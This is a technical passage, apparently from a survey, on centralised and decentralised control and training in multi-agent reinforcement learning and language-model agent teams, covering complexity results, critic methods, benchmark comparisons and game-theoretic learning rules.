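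Amato explains the rise by counting policies. With two possible observations and ten steps, an agent can face 1,023 different local histories. If it has two actions, it has 2¹⁰²³ local policies, and a team of two has the square of that number. But counting cannot be the full explanation, because a controller that sees both agents' observations has an easier problem despite having even more policies to choose from, with 349,525 joint histories and four joint actions for each. The controller can work out the best action for one history without deciding what it would do in other histories of the same length. An agent that sees only its own observations cannot do this, because its best action depends on what its partner will do, which depends on what the partner has seen. The planner therefore has to choose the two policies together.

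The proof by Bernstein and colleagues illustrates this with a tiling puzzle. The puzzle has a square grid with 1,024 cells on each side and a set of tile types, with rules about which types may lie next to each other. The environment picks two cells and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit, over 40 steps. Each agent then names a tile for its cell. If the cells are the same, the agents must name the same tile, and if they are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. Because neither agent knows which cell the other was given, they can be sure of passing only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of the whole grid, about a million cells. A controller that sees both cells needs only to choose two tiles that work for that pair.

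The planner in these results knows the whole model and writes every agent's policy. The added difficulty therefore comes from requiring the agents to act separately, and it would arise even under fully centralised learning. It also doesn't depend on the team lacking information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the problem is just as hard for two or more agents whose combined observations would reveal the exact state.

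A planner can translate a Dec-POMDP exactly into a problem for one decision-maker, who issues rules such as "copy your bit" instead of actions. The two-bit game has only 16 pairs of rules, but in general their number grows exponentially. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that no efficient translation of polynomial size can exist unless PSPACE and NEXP are the same class.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) attributes the difficulty of decentralised control mainly to each agent's need to remember its sequence of observations. The problem is only NP-complete if no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they see, and the combined observations reveal the state. Two rovers exploring separate valleys for a joint score could fit this description. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case even for a single agent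 with incomplete information, so centralising control doesn't help. All these results concern finding optimal policies in the worst case, while engineers usually accept good policies that may not be optimal.

### Agents that broadcast everything

Suppose the three robots send each other everything they see, and every message arrives before the next move. Each robot's local history then contains all the observations. Amato calls this model a multi-agent POMDP and notes that it does not specify whether control is central. One computer could choose all the actions, or each robot could work out the whole team's plan and carry out its own part. The team could behave identically in both cases, as long as the robots use the same rule to choose between equally good plans.

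Robots that plan for themselves in this way meet the autonomy condition while acting, because the messages are part of what each robot has observed. They do, however, break Van Eecke and Beuls's separate rule against broadcasting. If the radio fails, each robot can still use its policy to respond to what its own camera shows, whereas a robot waiting for a controller's orders has nothing to act on. How well the policy responds depends on whether its training included lost messages.

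Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, write the policy of such an agent as πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ, m₋ᵢ), where τᵢ is its own history and m₋ᵢ is the messages from all the other agents. They call execution decentralised because the agents communicate as peers and don't depend on a central unit that observes everything. In some of their tests, they account for the limited bandwidth of real channels by compressing each message with a mathematical transform, and the receiver recovers it with some loss.

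Their method is harder to classify than it looks from the policy formula, because agent i's message is a sum of encodings of every agent's history. Execution is decentralised if each agent computes this sum from encodings it has received, but a single program that reads all the histories and hands out the finished messages is a central process, even though each agent still picks its own action. To tell which it is, an engineer has to trace which numbers cross the channel and where the computation runs.

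### The Multi-Agent Transformer

Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, treated a team of agents as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. Their Multi-Agent Transformer has an encoder, which reads all the agents' current observations, and a decoder, which picks the actions one agent at a time. Each choice takes account of the choices before it:

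π(**a** | **o**) = π₁(a₁ | **o**) × π₂(a₂ | **o**, a₁) × π₃(a₃ | **o**, a₁, a₂)

Choosing in turn spares the robots from searching through every joint action. The three robots compare only 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 options instead of 216, and ten robots would compare 60 instead of about 60 million. Wen and colleagues justify this method with a theorem about advantages. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the team's average choice. The theorem states that a joint action's advantage equals the sum of the agents' individual advantages, if each is measured with the earlier agents' actions already fixed. So if every agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action also has a positive advantage.

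Amato argues that the Multi-Agent Transformer requires centralised execution, because each agent's factor in the policy depends on every agent's observations, and all but the first also depend on other agents' actions. Researchers often class the system as decentralised at execution, and its policy does have one factor per agent, but by the chain rule of probability any joint policy can be written this way, even a central controller's. In the two-bit game, the encoder would let the team answer correctly every time by showing each agent the other's bit. Seeing the earlier agent's action would not be enough, because the agent that answers first would still be right only half the time.

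Wen and colleagues also tested MAT-Dec, a decentralised variant in which each agent chooses its action from its own observation alone and the encoder is used only in training. The original could also run in a decentralised way if the agents shared their observations and each announced its action before the next one chose, but the tenth agent would then have to wait for nine announcements before every move.

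### Orchestrated and peer-to-peer teams of language models

Experiments with language-model agents have measured what a coordinator adds to a team. The coordinator in a "centralised" team usually controls less than the controller in the two-bit game, because it assigns tasks but leaves the workers to decide how to do them. The experiments therefore mostly compare ways of dividing work and exchanging messages.

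The broadest comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs a program simply joined together, peers who debated until they reached a consensus, workers under an orchestrator, and a hybrid of the last two. Their 260 configurations covered six benchmarks and nine models, the strongest being models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools, the same prompts and the same total budget for reasoning. The results for five of the benchmarks, as changes in success relative to a single agent, were:

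| Benchmark | Independent | Peer-to-peer | Orchestrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks, independent agents gained 1.7% and orchestrated teams lost 19.2%. Across all six benchmarks, peers succeeded in 47.7% of tasks, orchestrated teams in 46.3% and single agents in 46.6%. The type of task mattered far more than whether there was an orchestrator. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news while another searched company filings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting. An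 orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

Orchestrators caught some mistakes. Agents left out a fact they needed in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator, 11.2% among peers and 24.1% when working independently. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 4.4-fold in orchestrated teams, 7.8-fold among peers and 17.2-fold among independent agents, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's, and the growth in errors had no significant effect on success once the analysis accounted for other factors. Peers used almost as much computation as orchestrated teams, at 263% more than a single agent compared with 285% more.

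Extra agents tend to reduce success on tasks that a single agent already completes more than about 45% of the time, and this result held up best under the statistical checks. Stronger models exceed that rate on more tasks, so there may be less reason to use either kind of team as models improve.

#### Deciding who does what

A coordinator can stop agents from interfering with each other's work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents twenty programming subtasks. In one experiment each agent received its subtasks in advance, and in the other the agents claimed subtasks themselves and messaged each other about it. Teams with assigned work were typically 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while self-organising teams were 0.88 times as fast. The self-organising teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, against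 4 for teams with assigned work. Agents overwrote each other's files or started on functions before the parts they relied on existed.

One advantage of self-organisation was that agents could take over a slow teammate's unfinished work, which cut the typical wait for the slowest teammate from 2.64 to 1.42 seconds. The "centralised" condition in this study was only a fixed division of labour, with no orchestrator reading reports or issuing new orders. It therefore shows the value of a settled plan, which agents can also reach by other means.

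One way for agents to coordinate without central control is to take turns. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared a coordinator that assigned roles with a protocol in which agents worked in a fixed order, read the finished work of the agents before them, and chose their own roles. With sixteen agents, taking turns scored about 14% higher than the coordinator on one model and 12% higher on two others. It also scored 44% higher than a protocol in which eight agents chose at the same time, knowing only which roles they had held in earlier tasks. Those agents often duplicated each other's roles. Another language model graded the work, so the scores reflect how that model grades as well as the quality of the solutions.

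Taking turns resembles the decoder of the Multi-Agent Transformer, except that here each agent receives its predecessors' work as text and decides for itself. Fixing the order of turns is no more a form of central control than an experimenter choosing who speaks in a language game. In a separate test, one model did 3.5% better when free to choose its role, but another did 9.6% worse, so weaker models may need more direction.

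Agents can also bid for tasks. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, simulated four defenders who had 40 seconds to keep two or four intruders out of a region. In one team, a commander assigned every task. In another, each defender scored the available tasks, and the defenders exchanged these scores as bids until they agreed on who would do what. In the third, defenders used the same kind of scores, but each took the task it scored highest. Intruders got through in 32% of episodes against the commander's team, 15% against the bidding team and 29% against the independent defenders.

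All three teams shared reports of where the intruders were, so the independent defenders knew much of what their teammates knew. They still chased the same targets because they had no way to settle who would go after whom, and adding the auction roughly halved the breaches. The bidding team is harder to compare with the commander's team, because the commander's language model assigned tasks freely, while the models in the bidding team could only adjust a prepared formula. When Ullah and colleagues gave a cheap model more control over the bids, the breach rate rose by 38 percentage points, so part of the bidding team's success is due to the formula.

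#### When the centre fails

The defenders also show the risk of depending on one member. The commander-led team's breach rate rose by 10 points when messages disappeared in bursts, by 12 when one defender falsified its reports, and by 18 when radio range was short, though the last estimate is very uncertain. The bidding team's rate changed by no more than 5 points under any condition. Using a stronger model as commander cut breaches by 12 points on a perfect network and by 30 under false reports, so a more capable commander can partly offset this weakness.

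None of these teams was strictly decentralised, because the filter that kept the defenders from colliding used every agent's true position. Even the "independent" defenders failed the test P(aᵢ | hᵢ, e) = P(aᵢ | hᵢ), since their movements depended partly on information they had not sensed. This hardly matters for a study of who assigns tasks, but real drones would have to sense their teammates or communicate with them.

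#### Between the two extremes

Central control works better for tasks that require one consistent record. *MASkills* (2026) reports that centralised teams did best at answering questions about many past conversations, where agents with separate memories can contradict each other. It also reports that teams of peers did best on two benchmarks that reward independent searching.

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried fifteen arrangements from fully centralised to fully decentralised, using the same model and the same five agents each time. The fully decentralised system scored 95% on a collection of reasoning puzzles and the fully centralised one 22%, but on competition mathematics the centralised system led by 62% to 48%. In five of six test settings, an intermediate arrangement beat both extremes.

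Peng and colleagues caution against reading this as evidence for mixing the two kinds of control. One of the best intermediate settings sent all the work to the decentralised system, and another sent nearly all of it to the centralised one. In the intermediate settings, a coordinator first broke the problem into smaller pieces, which never happened at the extremes. The gain may have come from that step, regardless of which system solved the pieces.

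## Centralised and decentralised learning

Training has to produce the policies that a team's members act on, whoever directs the team, and central access to information is much more common during training than when the team acts. Amato sorts training methods into three schemes by the information that the learning algorithm can use. This algorithm is separate from the agent. It uses rewards to improve the policy, while a trained agent can act without them.

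| Scheme | Who picks the actions | What the learning algorithm can use |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution | One controller, from all the histories | Every agent's history, actions and observations, and the team reward |
| Centralised training for decentralised execution | Each agent, from its own history | The same, plus anything else the simulator offers, such as the true state |
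| Decentralised training and execution | Each agent, from its own history | For each agent, only its own history, actions and observations, and the team reward |

AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, uses centralised execution because one agent commands all the units. Agents that have to learn while they operate have no separate training phase in a simulator, so their learning has to be decentralised.

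### Forms of central access

"Centralised training" covers several kinds of access, and a method may use one without the others:

- Joint observations. The algorithm reads what every agent observed, and sometimes the true state of the simulator.
- Other agents' actions. The algorithm knows what the partners did, even if the learner could not see it.
- A shared critic. A critic is a learned estimate of how good a situation is, and a shared one estimates the prospects of the whole team.
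- Shared parameters. All agents use copies of one network, which learns from everyone's experience.
- Gradients. An error calculated for the team adjusts the weights of several networks at once. In value decomposition networks, for example, each agent has its own estimate of the value of its actions, and training adjusts all the networks so that their sum matches the team's return. Gradients can also pass from one agent to another through their messages.
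- Coordinated schedules. Agents take turns to learn, or use the same random seeds so that they all learn from the same episodes.

These forms of access affect what an agent learns to different degrees, and some matter less than one might expect.

### One update of each kind

Independent Q-learning is about the simplest decentralised method. Each agent keeps an estimate Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ. After each step it corrects the estimate:

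Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)]

Here r is the team reward, hᵢ′ is the agent's history after the step, and the maximum is over its next actions aᵢ′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards. Nothing in the formula refers to another agent.

Suppose one of the apple-collecting robots tries to lift an apple that is too heavy for it alone. It cannot see whether a second robot is helping, and its observation and action are the same either way. Its estimate for lifting is 0.4, α is 0.1, and the episode ends after this step, so there is no future reward to add. If the second robot helps, the reward is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.4 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.46. If the second robot does not help, the reward is 0 and the estimate falls to 0.36.

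A centralised-critic method has two parts. Each agent has an actor, which is its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), and the trainer has one critic V(**h**), which estimates the team's future reward from the joint history **h** = (h₁, h₂, h₃). After each step the trainer calculates how much better things went than the critic predicted:

δ = r + γV(**h**′) − V(**h**)

It then adjusts the critic's weights θ and each actor's weights ψᵢ:

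θ ← θ + βδ∇V(**h**)

ψᵢ ← ψᵢ + αδ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

The last line makes the action that agent i took more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative. (Amato's full version also discounts later steps.) Suppose nobody collects an apple in this step, but robot 2 moves next to a heavy apple where robot 1 is already waiting. The critic's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so with γ = 0.9 the surprise is δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. All three robots become slightly more likely to repeat what they did, including robot 3, which was turning in circles. Over many episodes, the credit and blame that robot 3 doesn't deserve should average out. The COMA method speeds this up by subtracting from each robot's credit the value the team could have expected if that robot had chosen its action by its usual policy and the others had acted as they did.

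After training, the trainer discards the centralised critic V(**h**), and each actor needs only hᵢ. The decentralised counterpart, independent actor-critic, replaces V(**h**) with a separate critic Vᵢ(hᵢ) for each agent. Both methods produce policies of the same form, so a finished agent's inputs do not show which method trained it.

### Why the environment seems to shift

Most reinforcement learning methods assume a stationary environment. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes this as an environment where the rules that determine rewards and what happens next do not change, so past experience remains a good guide.

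This assumption fails for the first robot when it tries to lift the heavy apple. If the second robot helps on 20% of occasions, lifting is worth 0.2 on average. If the second robot learns to help on 90% of occasions, lifting is worth 0.9, although the apple has not changed. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first robot's estimate would on average have reached only about 0.66 after ten more attempts. Meanwhile, the second robot is learning whether helping is worthwhile, which depends on how often the first robot tries to lift, so each robot's estimates lag behind the other's changing behaviour.

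An independent learner estimates the value of its action averaged over whatever its partners happened to do during training. If the partners stop learning, the average settles and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If they keep learning, independent Q-learning may never converge, and according to Amato, which assumptions would guarantee convergence is still an open question.

Deep Q-learning normally stores past episodes and learns from random samples of them. Early multi-agent versions did better without this memory, because with it the agents sampled different episodes and so adapted to different past versions of each other. In a later method, each agent stores its own part of every episode under the same index and uses the same random seeds, so that they all learn from the same moment at the same time. The agents don't read each other's data, but they must agree on the seeds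 and the memory size in advance.

### The climbing game

A small game that goes back to Claus and Boutilier's work on independent learners shows how averaging over a partner's behaviour can mislead an agent. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses this game. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the number in the corresponding cell of the payoff table.

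| | Agent 1: A | Agent 1: B | Agent 1: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to choose A. But at the start of training each agent explores more or less at random, so the average for agent 1 choosing A is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3. The averages for all the actions are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
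| Agent 1 | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 |
| Agent 2 | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |

C looks best to both agents, so both choose it more often. This makes A even less promising, since A is only worth choosing if the partner chooses it too. If agent 2 divides its other choices evenly between B and C, agent 1 does better with A than with C only when agent 2 chooses A at least 65% of the time, so neither agent has a reason to switch to A first.

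Lyu and colleagues found that a central critic does not solve this, even though it records the value of every cell and soon learns that A with A is worth 11. The trainer uses the critic's correct estimates to adjust agent 1's policy one round at a time, and the relevant cell in each round depends on what agent 2 chose. While agent 2 is still choosing at random, the signals for A are 11, −30 and 0 in equal proportions, which again average −6.3. In 50 runs per method, agents with a central critic and agents with separate critics both settled on C with C, worth 5. A central controller, which chooses both actions together, always found A with A.

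The cell with payoff 5 is not even a Nash equilibrium, since agent 2 could get 6 by switching to B. But switching raises agent 2's expected payoff only once agent 1 chooses C more than 92% of the time, assuming agent 1 splits its other choices equally between A and B. By then, agent 2's policy has shifted so far towards C that it may rarely try B.

Other ways of learning lead to other cells:

| Method | Central access during learning | Result |
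|---|---|---|
| Central controller | Everything, and it also chooses the actions | 11 |
| Separate actors with a central critic | Both agents' actions, and a shared critic | 5 |
| Separate actors with separate critics | None beyond the team reward | 5 |
| Taking turns to learn, starting from C with C | A coordinated schedule | 7 |
| Optimistic Q-learning | None beyond the team reward | 11 |

The first three results come from the experiments, and the other two follow from the payoffs. If only one agent learns at a time, agent 2 moves from C to B and gets 6, then agent 1 moves from C to B and gets 7. After that, neither agent can improve alone.

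The optimistic method, distributed Q-learning, never lowers an estimate. It keeps the best result that each action has ever brought and treats worse results as a partner's mistake. In this game, both agents' estimates for A reach 11 as soon as they have chosen it together once, which happens in one round out of nine if they explore at random. The method fails when rewards depend on chance. If C with C gave 20 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, optimistic agents would keep 20 as their estimate for C and prefer it to A, although the average reward for C with C is only 2. Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that lowers estimates after bad results, but by smaller steps than it raises them after good ones.

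Value decomposition would also have trouble here, despite its central access. If it fits a sum of two separate estimates to all nine cells with equal weight, each action's estimate is its average from the table above plus a constant, so both agents again choose C. A designer could instead let a central controller find the best cell and then train each agent to choose A. This works because neither agent needs information about the other when it chooses. It would fail in the game with two private bits, where each agent needs to know what the other has seen.

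### What a central critic adds

The climbing game is an instance of a general result. Before 2021, researchers commonly assumed that a central critic would help agents cooperate and make training more stable. Lyu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, central and separate critics give each policy the same expected gradient. The reason is that a fully trained separate critic has learned the average of the central critic's values over everything the partner might have seen and done:

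Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(hᵢ, hⱼ, aᵢ, aⱼ)]

The average is over the partner's history hⱼ and action aⱼ. The direction in which the trainer adjusts agent i's policy, ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), doesn't depend on either. The average update is therefore the same whether the critic does the averaging beforehand or it happens over many policy updates.

The proof assumes that histories have a fixed maximum length, that the policies have the same form under both methods, and that the critics have fully converged on the true values of the current policies. Lyu and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, because in practice the policies change before the critics converge. The two methods differ when the critics have not converged.

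A game about breakfast illustrates the difference between central and separate critics. One agent chooses cereal or pickles, and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk gives a reward of 3, pickles with vodka give 1, and the other combinations give 0. If the second agent chooses at random, a separate critic values cereal at 1.5. A central critic values it at 3 when the second agent chooses milk and 0 when it chooses vodka, so the updates are noisier, although their average is the same. In general, policy updates have at least as much variance with a central critic as with separate ones.

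The central critic has an advantage when the partner's behaviour changes. If the second agent learns to choose milk 90% of the time, the true value of cereal becomes 2.7, and a separate critic that still estimates 1.5 is biased until it has relearned. The central critic's values of 3 and 0 remain correct. Its updates are noisier, but its estimates don't go stale as the separate critic's do.

Lyu and colleagues found that central and separate critics performed about equally well in most of the simulated games they tried, including StarCraft combat tasks. Where the results differed, separate critics usually did better. In one game, two agents stand before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. They can listen for the tiger, and they do best if they both open the right door at the same moment. Agents trained with a central critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door in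 the first step, probably because their policies fluctuated too much to time a joint move. In another game, two agents had to catch a moving target together, and the central critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 cells, which increased the number of possible observations.

Many methods give the critic the simulator's true state in place of the agents' histories, and this extra information can also make the critic wrong. The tiger game has only two states, tiger on the left and tiger on the right, so such a critic gives the same value to a team that has heard the tiger on the left ten times as to one that has heard nothing, and listening appears worthless. A critic that receives both the state and the histories avoids this error, and Amato reports that it often performs best.

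Two popular methods, MAPPO with a central critic and IPPO with separate advantage estimates, also performed about equally well in most later comparisons. MAPPO did better when researchers hand-picked the information its critic received. But standard versions of IPPO train one network on all the agents' experience, so its success is not clear evidence for decentralised learning.

The equal gradients are relevant to the claim that agents trained with central access will fail with outsiders. If a central critic pushes policies in the same direction on average as separate critics do, it doesn't make agents more likely to adopt conventions that only they share. Agents trained with separate critics would be just as likely to settle on "keep left" when a stranger keeps right. However, the result covers only critics and average updates, so shared parameters need a separate argument.

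### Parameter sharing

Under parameter sharing, three robots train one common network, which gets three times as much experience as it would from a single robot. The robots can still behave differently because they observe different things. The trainer can also give each robot an identifying number as an input, so that the network can learn a different role for each. Amato classes parameter sharing as centralised training, even when nothing else in the method is centralised, because agents in separate places could not learn this way without a common network.

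Sharing a network can hide an agent's reliance on a partner just like itself. In the game with two private bits and no messages, agents that share one network and have no identifying numbers always follow the same rule, so the losing combination of a copier and a flipper cannot arise. Training therefore never penalises this reliance, and it does not prepare a copier for a flipper from another training run.

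If agents coordinate poorly with partners they did not train with, parameter sharing is therefore a more plausible cause than a central critic. Separately trained agents at least have to find a common convention with a partner that started out different, although they may then coordinate just as badly with a new partner.

### Training teams of language models

Until recently, developers mostly built teams of language models by prompting models that had never trained together. Researchers now also train such teams with multi-agent reinforcement learning. An agent's observation is usually the prompt it receives, and its action is its whole response. An episode of a few turns therefore contains only a few actions, each drawn from an enormous range of possible responses.

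Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of small models with a method called MAGRPO. In one task, one model wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a detailed one, without reading each other's text. The reward depended on the lengths of the two summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and their use of transition words. For each post, the pair made a group of G attempts, and the trainer compared the return of each attempt with the group's average:

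Â⁽ᵍ⁾ = R⁽ᵍ⁾ − (R⁽¹⁾ + … + R⁽ᴳ⁾)/G

When an attempt scored above average, both models became more likely to repeat what they had written in it. The trained pair scored 94.5% on a normalised scale, against 23.2% for untrained models working in parallel. Most of the gain came from getting the lengths right, as the score for length rose from 25.9% to 98.7%.

In a second task, the trained pair expanded abstracts into introductions and scored 93.1%. Untrained models that wrote in turn, with the second reading the first one's text, scored 87.7% and took twice as long. So training replaced some of the communication. These comparisons measure the benefit of training together over not training at all, and provide little evidence about which training scheme is best.

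Researchers disagree about whether this method is centralised or decentralised. Liu and colleagues describe the group average as a central estimate, and *History Matters* (2026) also presents the method as centralised training for decentralised execution. Amato, who helped develop the method, equates it with a decentralised policy gradient from 2000. The formula uses only the team's returns, so two separate programs could each calculate it if they received the same scores and knew which attempts belonged together. The label depends on whether one counts a team score as central information.

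*Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) then compared MAGRPO directly with one version that used a central critic and another that used separate critics. All three performed about equally well on short writing tasks with frequent rewards. The central critic did better on programming tasks with rare rewards and on longer tasks in Minecraft. On these tasks, MAGRPO needed far more samples and the separate critics had trouble converging.

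A method without a critic needs many samples because, at every turn, it must compare attempts that start from the same point. It therefore makes several attempts at the first turn, then several more from each of those at the next, and so on. For n agents, K attempts per branch and H turns, this takes nK(Kᴴ − 1)/(K − 1) responses. Two agents making four attempts per branch need 8 responses for one turn but 680 for four turns.

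The theorem about equal gradients assumes that the critics have converged, so these results don't contradict it. They suggest that with language models this assumption can fail badly for separate critics, perhaps because each one evaluates a long conversation from one side while the partner's behaviour keeps changing. Central information therefore seems to help in long tasks with rare rewards, at least with current methods.

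Researchers who train language models disagree about whether a central critic is worth using. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) calls central critics resource-intensive and unstable for models of this size, and instead updates every agent with the same normalised team return. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) argues that a critic with access to the full transcript and tool logs can detect patterns that no single agent could, such as repeated reviews that add nothing. After training, each agent receives only a limited view of the work.

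Parameter sharing is common in these teams too. One system covered in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, uses a single model as both planner and worker and trains the same weights for both roles. *DecArena* (2026) describes a similar procedure for decentralised teams, in which the current policy produces groups of eight complete team runs. Each decision in a run uses local information, but one process collects the decisions from all the runs, and the trainer updates the policy on them.

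*Stronger-MAS* (2025) distinguishes this arrangement from one in which each role has its own policy and learns only from its own data. Even in the second arrangement, all the policies start from the same base model, as they do in the experiments of *MAS-OPD* (2026). Two separately trained language models are therefore usually much more alike than two robots whose networks began with random weights. They share a language and many habits from the start, as two copies of one model do, so good results with such a pair are weak evidence about agents from different developers.

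Centralised execution also has a rough counterpart. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) describes systems in which one controller chooses which model to call for each query. In some of these systems, the controller uses human feedback to improve its choices. Like an orchestrator, it selects the model but does not determine the answer.

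### Hidden coordination in decentralised training

Decentralised training is only partly decentralised. Each agent learns from its own observations and actions, but it also receives the team reward, and the methods usually assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same episodes. Amato describes this concurrent learning as a hidden assumption. Without it, methods that have convergence guarantees lose them, though they may still work well in some settings.

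The mathematics of policy gradients shows how close this comes to central training. Because the joint policy is a product of the agents' policies, its logarithm is a sum:

log π(**a** | **h**) = log π₁(a₁ | h₁) + log π₂(a₂ | h₂) + log π₃(a₃ | h₃)

When a central trainer changes robot 1's weights, only the first term changes. So if all three robots receive the same return and update together, their separate steps add up to the same step a central trainer would take for the whole team. The robots coordinate through the shared reward and update schedule, without needing each other's observations.

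Whether this amounts to central control depends on where the reward comes from. If each robot can see that an apple has gone, it can work out the reward for itself, as the participants in a language game can when they see whether the game succeeded. The two summary writers could not, because their reward depended on how their texts compared in length and vocabulary, and neither could read the other's text. A program read both texts and computed a score, which changed how both models wrote. By the working definition this is central control during learning, but a narrow form, since each agent receives only one number per turn. It also assumes that the agents have the same goal, because otherwise one number could not serve as the reward for all of them.

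A common timetable is easier to reconcile with autonomy. No one controls agents that happen to learn at the same time, each by its own rule. But a program that starts and stops their learning, or holds some fixed while others improve, changes how several agents choose and needs access to all of them. Shared random seeds are a borderline case because the agents agree on them once, before learning anything, and no process intervenes afterwards.

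An agent's ability to adapt to an unfamiliar partner depends on the learning rule it has at the time, which need not be the rule that trained it. An independent learner can keep using its rule with any partner, as long as it receives some reward. A central critic's update requires the partner's history, which a person or another company's agent will not supply. A developer who has discarded the critic can still give a centrally trained agent an independent learning rule, because the agent's policy already works on local histories alone.

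An unfamiliar partner will not follow the team's training schedule and may use a different algorithm, so the guarantees for concurrent learning no longer apply. Learning is easier if the partner's behaviour is fixed, because the problem is then stationary and the agent can adapt using ordinary single-agent methods. If the partner is also adapting, the environment shifts again, and there is no trainer to coordinate the two agents' learning.

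## What agents can learn without knowing each other's payoffs

Game theorists have studied agents that adapt to one another without a trainer since at least the 1960s. Young (2016), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, explains that this is harder than learning alone because "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". In the usual setting, the same players play the same game repeatedly, and each wants a high payoff (the game theorist's word for reward). Unlike the team rewards of the previous section, payoffs may differ from player to player, and a player may not know what the others want.

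### How little a learner may know

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a learning rule uncoupled if it does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. A player's payoff function gives what that player would get from every combination of actions. An uncoupled learner knows its own payoff function and sees what everyone does, so it can work out what an action it did not take would have earned, but it doesn't know why the others act as they do.

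Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, also defines completely uncoupled rules, which use only the player's own past actions and the payoffs it received for them. Such a player has no table and may not know how many others there are, or that there are any. Write s(t) for everyone's actions in round t, sᵢ(t) for player i's action, rᵢ(t) for the payoff it received, and uᵢ for its payoff function. The probabilities with which it chooses its next action are then

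uncoupled: xᵢ(t) = fᵢ(s(1), …, s(t−1); uᵢ)

completely uncoupled: xᵢ(t) = fᵢ(sᵢ(1), rᵢ(1), …, sᵢ(t−1), rᵢ(t−1))

Decentralised learning belongs near the bottom of this scale. In a repeated game like the climbing game, independent Q-learning is completely uncoupled because the agent updates its estimates using only its own actions and rewards. If the agent also observes its partner's moves, it has some of the information an uncoupled rule can use, though usually not the payoff table. A trainer that adjusts one agent using another agent's separate reward falls outside the scale because its rule is coupled.

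With team rewards, all agents receive the same payoff. An agent that knows its own payoff table therefore knows everyone's, so uncoupledness does not limit what it knows about payoffs. The restriction matters when agents have different payoffs or cannot tell whether they do.

### The theorem

Hart and Mas-Colell asked whether any uncoupled rule always leads to a Nash equilibrium. They made the task easier by considering only games with exactly one equilibrium, so the players never have to choose between equilibria. If the rules could be coupled, the problem would be trivial, because each player could compute the equilibrium and move steadily towards it.

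Their assumptions are:

- Each player's state is its current mixed strategy, that is, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions (or, in one version, a point in a continuous range of actions).
- Strategies change continuously in time according to ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ), where x contains all the players' current strategies. The rule has no other memory and no randomness of its own.
- Fᵢ is continuously differentiable, so it has no jumps or kinks.
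- In every game of the family, play comes to rest at the equilibrium and reaches it from every starting point.
- The equilibrium is stable in a strong sense: after a small disturbance, play returns to it at an exponential rate.

The theorem states that no uncoupled rules satisfy all of this for certain families of games. Such a family can be as small as the set of all games whose payoffs are within some tiny distance of one particular game's. Earlier impossibility results, starting with Shapley's in 1964, concerned players who adjust roughly in the direction of higher payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell allow any uncoupled adjustment, and a designer may give each player a different rule matched to the others' rules. The players' lack of information about each other's payoffs is therefore enough to cause the failure.

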